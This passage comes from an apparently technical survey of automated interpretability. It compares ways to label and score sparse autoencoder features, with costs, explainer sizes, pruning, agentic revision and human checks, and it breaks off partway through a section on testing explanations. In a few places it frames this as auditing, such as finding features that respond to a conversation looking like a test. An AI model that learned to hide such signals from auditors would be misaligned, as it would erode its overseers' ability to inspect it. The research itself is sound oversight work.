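A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every text that activates the feature, but also many that don't. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". Simulation mostly penalizes labels that are too narrow, because researchers usually run it on the excerpts where the feature is most active. On those excerpts, a simulator given the broad label would predict activity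 on every "stop" and still score well.

In detection, the scoring model reads a label and a few excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether they are the ones where the feature is active. Both need only a yes or no per excerpt, so the output is very short. It helps to run both because a label that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

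Paulo and colleagues added two more scores that don't require written answers. Surprisal scoring measures whether a label makes the activating excerpts easier for a language model to predict. Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the label and the excerpts into vectors, then checks whether the label's vector is closer to those of the activating excerpts than to those of the others.

To see which scores people would agree with, they had human raters judge how well 81 labels fit 700 excerpts. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and each score. The prices are from their paper, and all token counts are for 100 excerpts per feature.

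| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 for simulation overall |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 | 0.60 for simulation overall |
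| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 with an embedding model | not applicable | 0.32 |

Fuzzing agreed with people at least as well as simulation did. It cost about a fifth as much as one-pass simulation and roughly a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation. Surprisal's agreement with people was about as weak as embedding's, at 0.34. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for quickly separating bad labels from good ones, not for final judgments.

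Detection and fuzzing have their own blind spot, because the inactive excerpts are usually random. Random text rarely contains "stop", so a scoring model with the label "the word stop" would make few mistakes. EleutherAI proposed taking the inactive excerpts from features with similar directions, which would be harder to tell apart from the active ones.

They also tested 300 labels in reverse, by asking a model to write ten sentences that should activate each feature. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences didn't activate the feature, either because the model wrote poor sentences or because the labels left out context that affects when the feature activates. In their early fuzzing tests, the scoring model was also very bad at recognizing excerpts with the wrong tokens marked. A high score is therefore better evidence that a label covers the right texts than that it excludes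 the wrong ones.

### What labeling has cost since 2024

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. These estimates use 2024 prices and assume very little scoring. EleutherAI listed prices per million features of $3,400 for writing labels with Claude and $2,540 for scoring each on five excerpts. For 1.5 million features, this comes to $8,910, close to the $8,500 estimate. In its own experiments, EleutherAI used 70 excerpts per feature.

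In newer estimates from 2025, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B at $200 per million features. This looks low, because they showed the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each per feature, and those examples alone would cost about $435 at the price per token implied by their scoring costs. By either figure, scoring labels costs far more than writing them. Detection with 100 excerpts costs $5,880 per million features with Llama and $55,000 with Claude.

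The 2026 prices in the break-even example give similar totals, about $350 per million labels and $5,600 per million scores. The large saving came from replacing simulation, and falling prices have added little. On a tight budget, the first things to consider are how many excerpts to use per score and whether every label needs thorough scoring.

### How large the explainer has to be

EleutherAI compared explainers of different sizes on 350 GPT-2 features and found that better models wrote better labels. But in later tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person. They note that they had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took more computation without significantly improving the labels.

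A smaller scoring model gives lower scores to the same labels, so scores from different scoring models aren't comparable.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce showed that a model with only 8 billion parameters can, after fine-tuning, both write labels and simulate activations from them. They labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, relying mainly on sampling many candidate labels and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron, the five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. With a single sample, they could easily have ended up with the label that scored 0.01.

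Sampling many candidates requires a simulator that takes little compute, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the activation at each token directly. The fine-tuned model needed no worked examples or placeholders, which made the prompt much shorter.

They then fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best labels. It wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it to produce the best one on the first try. The original model would have needed about 150 samples to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50. They also used the best labels for 8,000 neurons to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, which scored slightly higher. The published labels nevertheless come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, because the lab could run it faster through an API than Llama on its own GPUs. Both small models are available from the model-sharing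 site Hugging Face.

Writing the labels cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, for a total of $0.046 per neuron. That is several times the cost of a label and a detection score in Paulo and colleagues' Llama pipeline, but it covered 25 candidate labels for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Each candidate, including its score, therefore cost less than a tenth of a cent.

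On 100 random neurons, the automated labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert. The fine-tuned simulator might have worked better with the kind of label it was trained on, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama. Both scores were lower, but the automated labels still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, labeling the whole model by hand would take about 27,500 hours.

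### Asking the model about its own features

The standard pipeline needs example texts for every feature and an explainer to read them. *Self-Explaining SAE Features* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024) proposes a method that needs neither. As Paulo and colleagues describe it, the researcher prompts the target model for the meaning of a placeholder token and inserts the feature at that token. The model's answer becomes the label. SelfIE and Patchscopes use the same approach, but insert an activation from a text instead of a feature.

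The method needs no training and uses a very short prompt, but the labels are often poor. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar untrained method on Llama-3.1-8B and had a judge compare its labels with Neuronpedia's. The best of five attempts scored 40 out of 100, while copying the label of the most similar feature in a labeled set scored 58. The untrained method did slightly better than copying when the test was to predict activations. Li and colleagues also note that untrained methods need a lot of tuning.

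Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model to label features. They inserted a feature's direction into the prompt as if it were a token and trained the model to write the label that Neuronpedia had stored for that feature. The trained model can label a new feature without any example texts.

The fine-tuned Llama can also learn from few labels. With 1,024 labeled features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the available training data, it reached 71 percent of its final score. At the prices above, writing and scoring that many labels for 31 layers would cost about $190, compared with $24,000 for all four million features, but the auditor would get worse labels for the rest of the dictionary.

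### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider

Li and colleagues asked whether the explainer should be a copy of the target model. A more capable model might write better labels, but a model might also have what they call privileged access, an advantage in explaining its own computations because it already uses the same internal representations.

The researchers trained several explainers on features from Llama-3.1-8B. Explainers whose activations differ in size from Llama's also needed an adapter, a matrix that converts Llama's vectors to the right length. The researchers then tested all the explainers on features left out of training and on two things that none had been trained to describe: whole activations, and the difference between the activations for two sentences that differ in one fact. The table shows how well the resulting text predicted activations, as a correlation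 multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained adapter at the start | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter trained beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
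| Label of the most similar feature in any layer | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 43.3 | not available | not available |

The 8-billion-parameter target model explained its own features better than a model nearly nine times its size. The larger model caught up on features when its adapter was first trained to match the two models' activations. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from having to learn to read unfamiliar vectors. The target model still did much better at explaining whole activations and activation differences.

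The evidence for privileged access was less clear in two other experiments. In the first, Li and colleagues replaced some of a model's activations for a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and trained explainers to predict how the output would change. Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly in 64 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for Llama. However, Qwen still reached 60 percent when the researchers withheld the inserted activation, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on that activation.

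In the second, the explainers had to predict how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior exactly 33 percent of the time, while Llama predicted its own only 18 percent of the time. Each explainer still did better on its own model than on the other one.

A copy of the target model is a sensible default for labelling features, mainly because it is small and needs little training data. The results don't show that it will beat a stronger model on every task, and all the models in these experiments are small by current standards.

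### Labels from the feature's direction alone

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) develops the same idea for the Gemma 3 models. Its verbalizer receives a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", with the feature's direction added to the vectors at the last few tokens, and writes a label of at most 15 tokens. Training changes only the layers after the insertion point, so the feature's direction keeps its original meaning.

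A judge compared the new labels with Neuronpedia's and counted a match if the two meant the same, overlapped strongly or were directly associated. The best verbalizer, with 27 billion parameters, produced matching labels for 52 to 56 percent of features sampled from the whole dictionary. Without training, the same model did so for less than 2 percent. Training on as few as 1,500 examples raised this to around 40 percent.

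Performance depended heavily on the model's size and the layer. On the same type of test, with 12,000 training examples, the 27-billion-parameter model reached 48 percent at layer 16 and 25 percent at layer 53. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 20 percent at an early layer and 4 percent at a late one. Inserting the feature later leaves fewer layers to process it, which may explain part of the decline.

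A trained verbalizer also worked on a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer, where it matched 64 to 66 percent of labels from the whole dictionary. With an adapter, the 27-billion-parameter verbalizer could label features from smaller models. It did slightly better than the 1-billion-parameter model's own verbalizer and somewhat worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's.

The savings are modest for a single dictionary. At the prices above, labelling 262,144 features would cost about $90 with the standard pipeline and about $16 with *SAEVerbalizer*, assuming a prompt of 100 tokens. Someone also has to assemble reliable training examples and train the verbalizer first. *SAEVerbalizer* is more attractive for researchers who keep training new dictionaries for the same layer, because they don't have to search for example texts again for each one. It doesn't remove the cost of scoring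 the labels.

Scoring is hard to skip because many stored labels are wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check, done before training, of 200 random features from one Gemma dictionary. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 percent of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. If that rate held for the dictionary in the break-even example, the $777 would pay for about 15,000 good labels, or 5 cents each. Other layers and dictionaries could be much better or worse.

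The match rates above come only from features whose labels passed a strict quality filter, so they don't apply to a whole dictionary. A match shows only that two labels agree, and both could be wrong.

### What labels based on top examples miss

Most stored labels describe the texts in which a feature is most active. During an audit, the feature will often be much less active, and the label may not apply. Paulo and colleagues tested this by drawing the scoring excerpts evenly from ten levels of activation. Labels based only on the top examples were more specific and better at ruling out inactive texts, but they became less accurate as activation weakened.

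Showing the explainer examples from the whole range of activations improved the overall scores, although some labels became too broad to be useful. A researcher who scores labels only on top examples won't see this problem. Choi and colleagues, who used top examples, report that the behavior they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their labels might not describe. An auditor can reduce this risk by ignoring weak activations, but will then miss some real cases.

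Short excerpts cause a similar problem. An explainer given 32 tokens per example can't detect that a feature depends on text several paragraphs earlier. If a feature responds to a whole conversation looking like a test, the explainer could easily label it based on whatever words happened to be nearby.

Some features are also hard to understand from the input alone. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern until it was given the next words that the feature made more likely, which were female pronouns such as "her", "she" and "herself".

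A label can score well at predicting what activates a feature without describing the feature's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's neuron labels both as descriptions of what activates a neuron and as claims about what the neuron causes. Citing that work, Paulo and colleagues say existing scores don't measure how well a label predicts the effect of changing a neuron.

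### Labels based on outputs and weights

One remedy is to label a feature by what it does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues have the target model write text with and without artificially activating the feature, and have an explainer describe the difference. To score the label $z$, they measure how much more probable it becomes for a reader who sees the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

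Intervention scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is very easy to describe. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of these features made the model write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. The drawback of intervention scoring is the compute it requires, since the target model has to generate new text for every feature.

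It is much cheaper to read a feature's effects from the model's weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate two lists of token scores for each feature $i$:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = w^{\text{enc}}_i W_E^\top, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = N(d_i)\, W_U$$

Here $w^{\text{enc}}_i$ is the vector the SAE uses to detect the feature, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $W_E$ contains the model's token embeddings. $N$ and $W_U$ are the same as in the logit lens. The first list shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature, and the second shows which output tokens it promotes. Producing these lists requires no example texts and no explainer.

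The top output tokens for one feature of Gemma-2-9B included "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", but many features have no such theme. Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a theme if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated the list. About 24 percent of Gemma-2-2B's features and 26 percent of Gemma-2-9B's passed all three tests for output tokens. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median for one layer two thirds of the way through each model.

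In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had a clear theme in their output tokens, while more than half did in the last layer. Input tokens showed the reverse pattern. An auditor who looked only at output tokens would therefore learn very little about the model's early features.

Liu and Deng also tested whether the output lists reflect real effects. They switched off features that had passed the tests and compared the effects with those of switching off other, equally strong features at the same positions. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the feature with a clear theme had the larger effect on its top token.

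A list of tokens is less informative than a good sentence, and it can't describe a feature that mainly affects where later layers direct their attention. But the list takes almost no compute to produce, so it makes sense to give it to the explainer along with the example texts. Liu and Deng report that earlier work on output-based labels did roughly this with the tokens a feature promotes. EleutherAI found that adding such information did not significantly raise scores on average. Those scores measured only whether a label predicts the input texts, though, so a better description of a feature's effects would not have raised them.

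### What free text can express and a dictionary can't

Even perfect labels would describe only the parts of an activation that the SAE has learned to represent. Like the short phrases from a lens, a list of labels also leaves out how its items are related. For the carrot line, the labels "rabbits", "rhymes" and "humorous verse" would fit both a model planning to rhyme on "rabbit" and one that has just read a funny poem about rabbits.

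*SAEVerbalizer* gives a small example of how free text can connect such items. When the researchers inserted two features at once, one labeled as river names and the other as overflowing, the verbalizer wrote "river overflow". Features for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". These are selected examples, and the verbalizer may simply have produced the most natural combination. Still, a lookup would have returned two separate labels for the reader to combine.

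In Li and colleagues' results on whole activations, the fine-tuned Llama's descriptions scored 49.7, while the label of the most similar feature scored 38.9, or 40.7 if the feature had to come from the same layer. This rough comparison is somewhat unfair to dictionaries, because an auditor would normally look up all the active features instead of a single similar one. But it suggests that one label is a poor substitute for describing the whole activation.

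An auditor can use both methods by looking up labels at every position, which takes very little compute once the dictionary exists, and generating full explanations only where relevant features are active. Torrielli and colleagues tested thirteen signals for choosing positions, but none used feature labels, so it is unclear how much better this would be than their ranker. It would still miss anything that has no feature or has the wrong label, so the auditor should also explain some random positions, as before.

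## Choosing which features to label and how much to spend on each

Most of the $777 for labeling and scoring a dictionary would go to features unrelated to the behavior an auditor is studying. An auditor who can tell in advance which features matter can label only those and put more work into each one.

### Pruning before labeling

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) finds the features that affect a model's answer to a prompt and labels only those. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that read from one layer and write to several later ones. The transcoders have 524,288 features for Llama-3.2-1B and 425,984 for Gemma-2-2B.

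The method compares two versions of each prompt. One of the clean prompts begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", and the right answer is "Arthur". A corrupted version could use other names, so that the model no longer favors Arthur. The score of feature $f$ at position $t$ is

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)} M$$

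Here $M$ measures the answer, such as how much more likely the model is to output "Arthur" than "Ruby". $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature adds at a later point $s$ in the model. The gradient gives the effect of a small change at $s$ on $M$.

Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. If each unit of activation raises $M$ by 0.2 through one later layer and lowers it by 0.05 through another, the score is 2 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.3. The method keeps the $K$ features with the largest absolute scores. It computes all the scores from one forward pass and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. Testing the features one at a time would take more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt.

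Writing a label with GPT-5.2 and evaluating it with GPT-5 mini costs about $0.0235 per feature. Evaluation accounts for 86 percent of the tokens.

| Features labeled for Llama-3.2-1B | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active on one prompt | 4,188 | $98 |
| Kept for one prompt, $K = 100$ | 100 | $2.35 |
| Kept for at least one of 2,000 prompts | 4,400 | $103 |
| Whole dictionary | 524,288 | $12,321 |

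The first two rows count a feature again at each position where it is active, so the real costs would be somewhat lower.

The 119-fold saving in the last two rows depends on the prompts being alike. Keeping 100 features for each of 2,000 prompts gives 200,000 selections but only 4,400 different features, because all the prompts follow the same few templates. An auditor with varied transcripts would have to label many more features. The dollar saving also depends on using an expensive method to evaluate labels. At the prices used for the $777 dictionary, labeling and scoring all 524,288 features would cost about $3,100, and labeling them without scoring would cost less than $200. Pruning is therefore most useful for deciding which labels to score or improve.

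The prices leave out the pruning itself, which took about 24 hours on one A40 GPU for 2,000 prompts.

### What pruning can discard

Keeping only 100 features per prompt loses much of the model's behavior. Chen, He and Mesgarani found that Llama retained 34 percent of its preference for the right name when only the 100 kept features were active, 43 percent with 200 and 76 percent with 800. Labeling 800 features for one prompt would cost up to $18.80. Pruning still worked far better than picking active features at random, which took about 4,000 features to match the model's output as closely as pruning did with 100.

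A tight limit can remove features that people need to understand the result. For example, one feature was active on the "and" between "Arthur" and "Ruby", marking the two names as a pair. The method kept this feature when the limit was $K = 100$ but dropped it at $K = 50$.

Scoring features separately can also miss those that matter only in combination. A more elaborate version of the method tests whether features just below the cutoff have more effect when combined with features already kept. With 50 features, it matched the model's output about as well as the basic version did with 75. The advantage disappeared with larger sets.

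A more basic problem for auditors is that the score depends on the output they choose to measure. If a model recognizes a test but doesn't change its answer, the features involved would score close to zero. They would also score zero if both versions of the prompt looked equally like a test, since $\Delta a_f$ would be zero. An auditor could instead compare a test with a version rewritten to look like ordinary use and keep the features whose activations change most, whatever their effect on the answer, but this would also keep many irrelevant features.

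### Keeping features that recur across dictionaries

A second filter is to label only the features that appear in two dictionaries trained on the same activations. SAE training starts from random numbers, so the two dictionaries contain partly different features, and the ones they share might be easier to interpret. This filter doesn't require a particular prompt or an output to measure.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They matched the features of one 2,048-feature dictionary one-to-one with those of two others, and defined a feature's stability as

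$$\text{stability}(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\cos(d_i, d'_i)| + |\cos(d_i, d''_i)|\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $d'_i$ and $d''_i$ are the directions of its matches. They called features stable if they scored at least 0.5.

To find out which features had a recognizable pattern, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five protein fragments at a time. Four came from places where the feature was active, and Claude had to identify the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, and a feature passed if Claude succeeded at least half the time.

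Running the odd-one-out test on all 141 features cost $28.76, and 17 passed, or $1.69 per passing feature. Testing only the 17 features classed as stable would have cost $2.94, and nine would have passed, or $0.33 each. These costs cover only the test calls, not writing the labels. The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for the reduction in calls per passing feature runs from 2.2-fold to 8.5-fold. Jedryszek and Crook also chose these rarely active features after an earlier comparison on more frequently active ones had found no benefit from stability.

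Filtering by stability requires training two additional dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook did not record what theirs cost to train, but they expect two more to cost more than the $28.76 for testing everything. For all 2,048 features, they estimate that testing would cost $420 without the filter and $43 with it. The filter would therefore save money only if the two dictionaries cost less than $377 in total, and it would still miss about half of the finds.

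A simpler filter uses only one dictionary. It keeps a feature if a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, occupies at least half of the positions where the feature is active. This filter selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed. At the average price of $0.20 per feature tested, that would be about $0.36 per passing feature found. Five of the 17 were for sites with a specific biological function, such as binding zinc. The simpler filter kept four of these five, while filtering by stability kept only one.

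The simpler filter may have worked partly because of the judge, Claude. A rule based only on the amino acids identified the odd fragment 36 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Claude, so Claude may have noticed little besides the amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the filter after seeing these results, and have not tested it on new features. A similar filter for text would favor features that respond to a single word and would probably discard those that respond to a whole situation, such as a conversation that looks like a test.

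The experiment also shows that limiting a judge's output to save money can make it much less accurate. On 20 features with known answers, Claude's accuracy was 17 percent with a limit of 16 tokens and 97 percent with a limit of 512. Difficult features also took longer answers, so an estimate based on easy ones had understated the output tokens by a factor of 2.2.

### Whether testing and revising improves a label

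In one-shot labeling, a model writes a label once and the result is kept. An agent can instead test the label on new text and revise it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents such a system, called InterpAgent. For each candidate label, it writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that shouldn't, then runs the target model on them. It compares the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores, and uses the weakest results to write the next label.

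One feature in Gemma 2 had the one-shot label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". This label didn't mention that the examples were in informal French, but InterpAgent's revised labels did.

InterpAgent, run with GPT-4o mini on 26 features, averaged 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and $0.0061 per feature. That was 34 times the cost of one-shot labeling, which took one call, 727 tokens and $0.0002. Running InterpAgent on a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $800, similar to labeling and scoring it with the standard pipeline. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that InterpAgent would cost $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, or about $16,000 for the whole dictionary.

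To see whether the revised labels were better, they ranked each one-shot label against up to four revisions.

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

Each feature has four revised labels and only one original, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80 percent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that rate, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it. In its largest run, with 1,500 features, the one-shot label ranked first for 39 percent of features, and no single round of revision produced the top label for more than 18 percent.

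Choosing the best of five labels can still help, but an auditor could also do that with five one-shot labels, much as Choi and colleagues did with many more candidates. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did not compare revision with this approach, so their results don't show that revision is worth doing.

The evidence for a second agent, DAFI, is somewhat stronger. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had it describe what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are related. They score the description of what activates a feature as

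$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

where $A$ is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature, and $B$ is the share of similar but non-matching texts that don't. A description that is too broad tends to lower $B$.

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for an earlier agent called SAGE. On 250 features, DAFI's descriptions improved from 83.3 to 93.3 percent between its first attempt and its final choice, while the score for describing effects on the output rose much more, from 32.5 to 69.5 percent. Revision therefore seems most useful for an auditor who wants to know how a feature affects the output. That description often differs from the description of what activates the feature. For example, one feature was active on text about tourism and made the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu.

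DAFI used the same measures to guide its revisions and kept the best result from up to ten rounds, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tests. Two researchers rated 40 of the features without seeing the scores. They agreed with the automatic pass or fail decisions about the relation between inputs and outputs for 95 and 92.5 percent of features. Their agreement supports the scoring, but the researchers did not compare the first descriptions with the final ones.

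DAFI is also expensive. It used about 758,000 tokens per feature, 45 times as many as InterpAgent. At the $0.30 per million input tokens used earlier, this comes to at least $0.23 per feature, or $30,000 for a dictionary of 131,072. More tokens didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues let Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, work on 25 features without a budget limit, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature and scored 94 percent on inputs but only 55 percent on outputs.

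DAFI reduces the work partly by saving notes on successful revisions. With notes from 120 features it had already interpreted, the share of 50 new features that passed all its tests rose from 58 to 92 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement in the pass rate came from the first 20 features.

The other is to find activating text without searching a large collection. DAFI can insert each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary into a short template and record which ones activate the feature. Including follow-up searches, this takes about 595,000 token positions for one feature, compared with 4.7 million for an ordinary search. The first pass can be reused for any number of features, but the follow-up searches add about 83,000 positions per feature on average, so the ordinary search takes fewer positions after about 50 features. Labels based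 on the templates scored slightly lower, at 88.5 percent.

### Reducing the cost of human ratings

Language models wrote and scored nearly all of these labels, so an auditor may want people to check the most important ones. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for a model that recognizes images, having three people judge whether one label applies to each of 50,000 images would cost about $600. This check also tests the label on images where the neuron is only weakly active or inactive.

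A random sample costs less but can easily miss a rare concept. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, 300 random images have a 74 percent chance of including none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which favors informative images and then corrects for having done so. The probability of choosing image $i$ is

$$q_i \propto \left|\tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{c}_i + \epsilon\right|$$

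where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\tilde{c}_i$ is a small model's guess at whether the label applies, both measured relative to their averages. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives the other images a chance too. An image that is 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling then counts one twentieth as much in the result. Without a model to make the guesses, choosing images by the square of their activation also reduces the cost, though not by as much.

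Raters also make mistakes, about 13 percent of the time in a small trial. If a concept appears in 1 percent of images, one rater looking at 1,000 random images would correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 129. Taking the majority vote of three raters helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule takes this into account. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that the label applies, the probability that it does is

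$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the share of images to which the label applies. With $\eta = 0.13$ and $\beta = 0.01$, two votes out of three give a probability of only 6 percent, although a majority vote would count the image as a match. Three out of three give 75 percent. The small model's guess can replace $\beta$ for each image. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which may not hold for confusing images.

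In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues reported that sampling cut the cost of a study about 30-fold and better use of ratings cut it another fivefold, from $108,000 to $720 overall. The 2026 version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, reports smaller savings of about 13-fold and threefold, or about 40-fold together. At that rate, checking one label would cost about $15 instead of $600, and the whole study would cost about $2,700. Checking labels for text would probably cost more, because reading an excerpt takes longer than looking at a picture.

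### Labels that fit several features

A label can score well and still fit other features equally well. Chen, He and Mesgarani found one feature in Llama-3.2-1B for words that start with "J" and another for the name "Jacob". On a text about Jacob, either label would correctly predict that either feature is active.

When EleutherAI replaced the random inactive excerpts with ones from each feature's ten nearest neighbors, the scoring model's accuracy fell from more than 80 percent to about chance. Some of the drop was unavoidable because similar features are often active on the same text and the test did not exclude such cases.

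The overlap matters little to an auditor searching for transcripts that mention a test, who can check every feature with a suitable label. But an auditor who wants to switch off the feature responsible for a behavior has to know which one it is, and a label that fits ten features equally well leaves a one in ten chance of picking the right one. Scoring the label against the neighbors' excerpts costs about as much as an ordinary detection score. If several rewrites fail to separate the features, treating them as a group makes more sense than paying for more revisions.

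A feature can also need several labels. For one Gemma feature, InterpAgent found similar support for "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". It reports both labels and marks the feature as having more than one meaning. This is more useful than one broad label such as "technical text".

### Why the prices can't be ranked

The dollar figures in this section pay for different work, so the lowest one doesn't identify the best method.

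| Price | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0235 per feature, *PIE* | Writing a label and evaluating it | Pruning |
| $0.33 or $1.69 per find, Jedryszek and Crook | Odd-one-out tests, including those on features that failed | Writing labels, training dictionaries |
| $0.0061 per feature, InterpAgent | Writing, testing and revising labels with a small model | Running the target model |
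| About $15 per label, Oikarinen and colleagues | Human ratings of images | Writing the label |

The $0.33 per find is 14 times the $0.0235 in the first row, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things. Jedryszek and Crook divide the cost of all their tests by the number of features that passed, while *PIE* counts every feature, including those with poor labels. The figures also come from models that differ in cost and quality.

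### A tiered procedure

An auditor can label many features cheaply, then do more work on fewer of them at each later stage. The costs below are for a dictionary of 131,072 features at the prices given earlier.

1. **Label everything once.** Stored labels are free if they exist. Otherwise, one-shot labels for the whole dictionary cost about $46, so there is little reason to prune at this stage.

2. **Score the features that might matter.** A judge model picks out labels related to the audit's question. The auditor adds features that strongly affect the behavior, and features whose activations differ most between transcripts with and without it. Detection scores for 5,000 features cost about $28.

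3. **Improve the labels that need it.** These are labels with low scores, labels that also fit neighboring features, and labels for the features with the largest effects. The auditor first writes several new labels for each and keeps the best. If 200 features still have poor labels, an agent like InterpAgent can revise them for about $25 with a large model. A more thorough agent like DAFI makes sense for perhaps 20 features that the auditor plans to switch on or off, at $5 or more in total.

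4. **Have people check the labels that support a conclusion.** Ten labels would cost about $150 at the rate for images. This is more than all the earlier stages together, so it should come last, once the auditor knows which labels the conclusion depends on.

5. **Sample the features that stage 2 left out.** Scoring 500 of them at random costs about $3, and a person can read their labels in under an hour. If none turn out to be relevant, the share of relevant features among those left out is probably below 0.6 percent. That could still be more than 700 features, so the auditor shouldn't conclude that nothing else in the dictionary matters.

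## Testing whether an explanation is true

Researchers can score a feature label by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active. An explanation of a single activation makes no such prediction, and there is no ground truth for what the activation encodes. NLA training rewards whatever helps reconstruction, so a high FVE doesn't show that an explanation is true.

### Recovering, identifying and describing an activation

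An explanation can have any of three properties:

- A reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
- It picks out this activation from a set of others.
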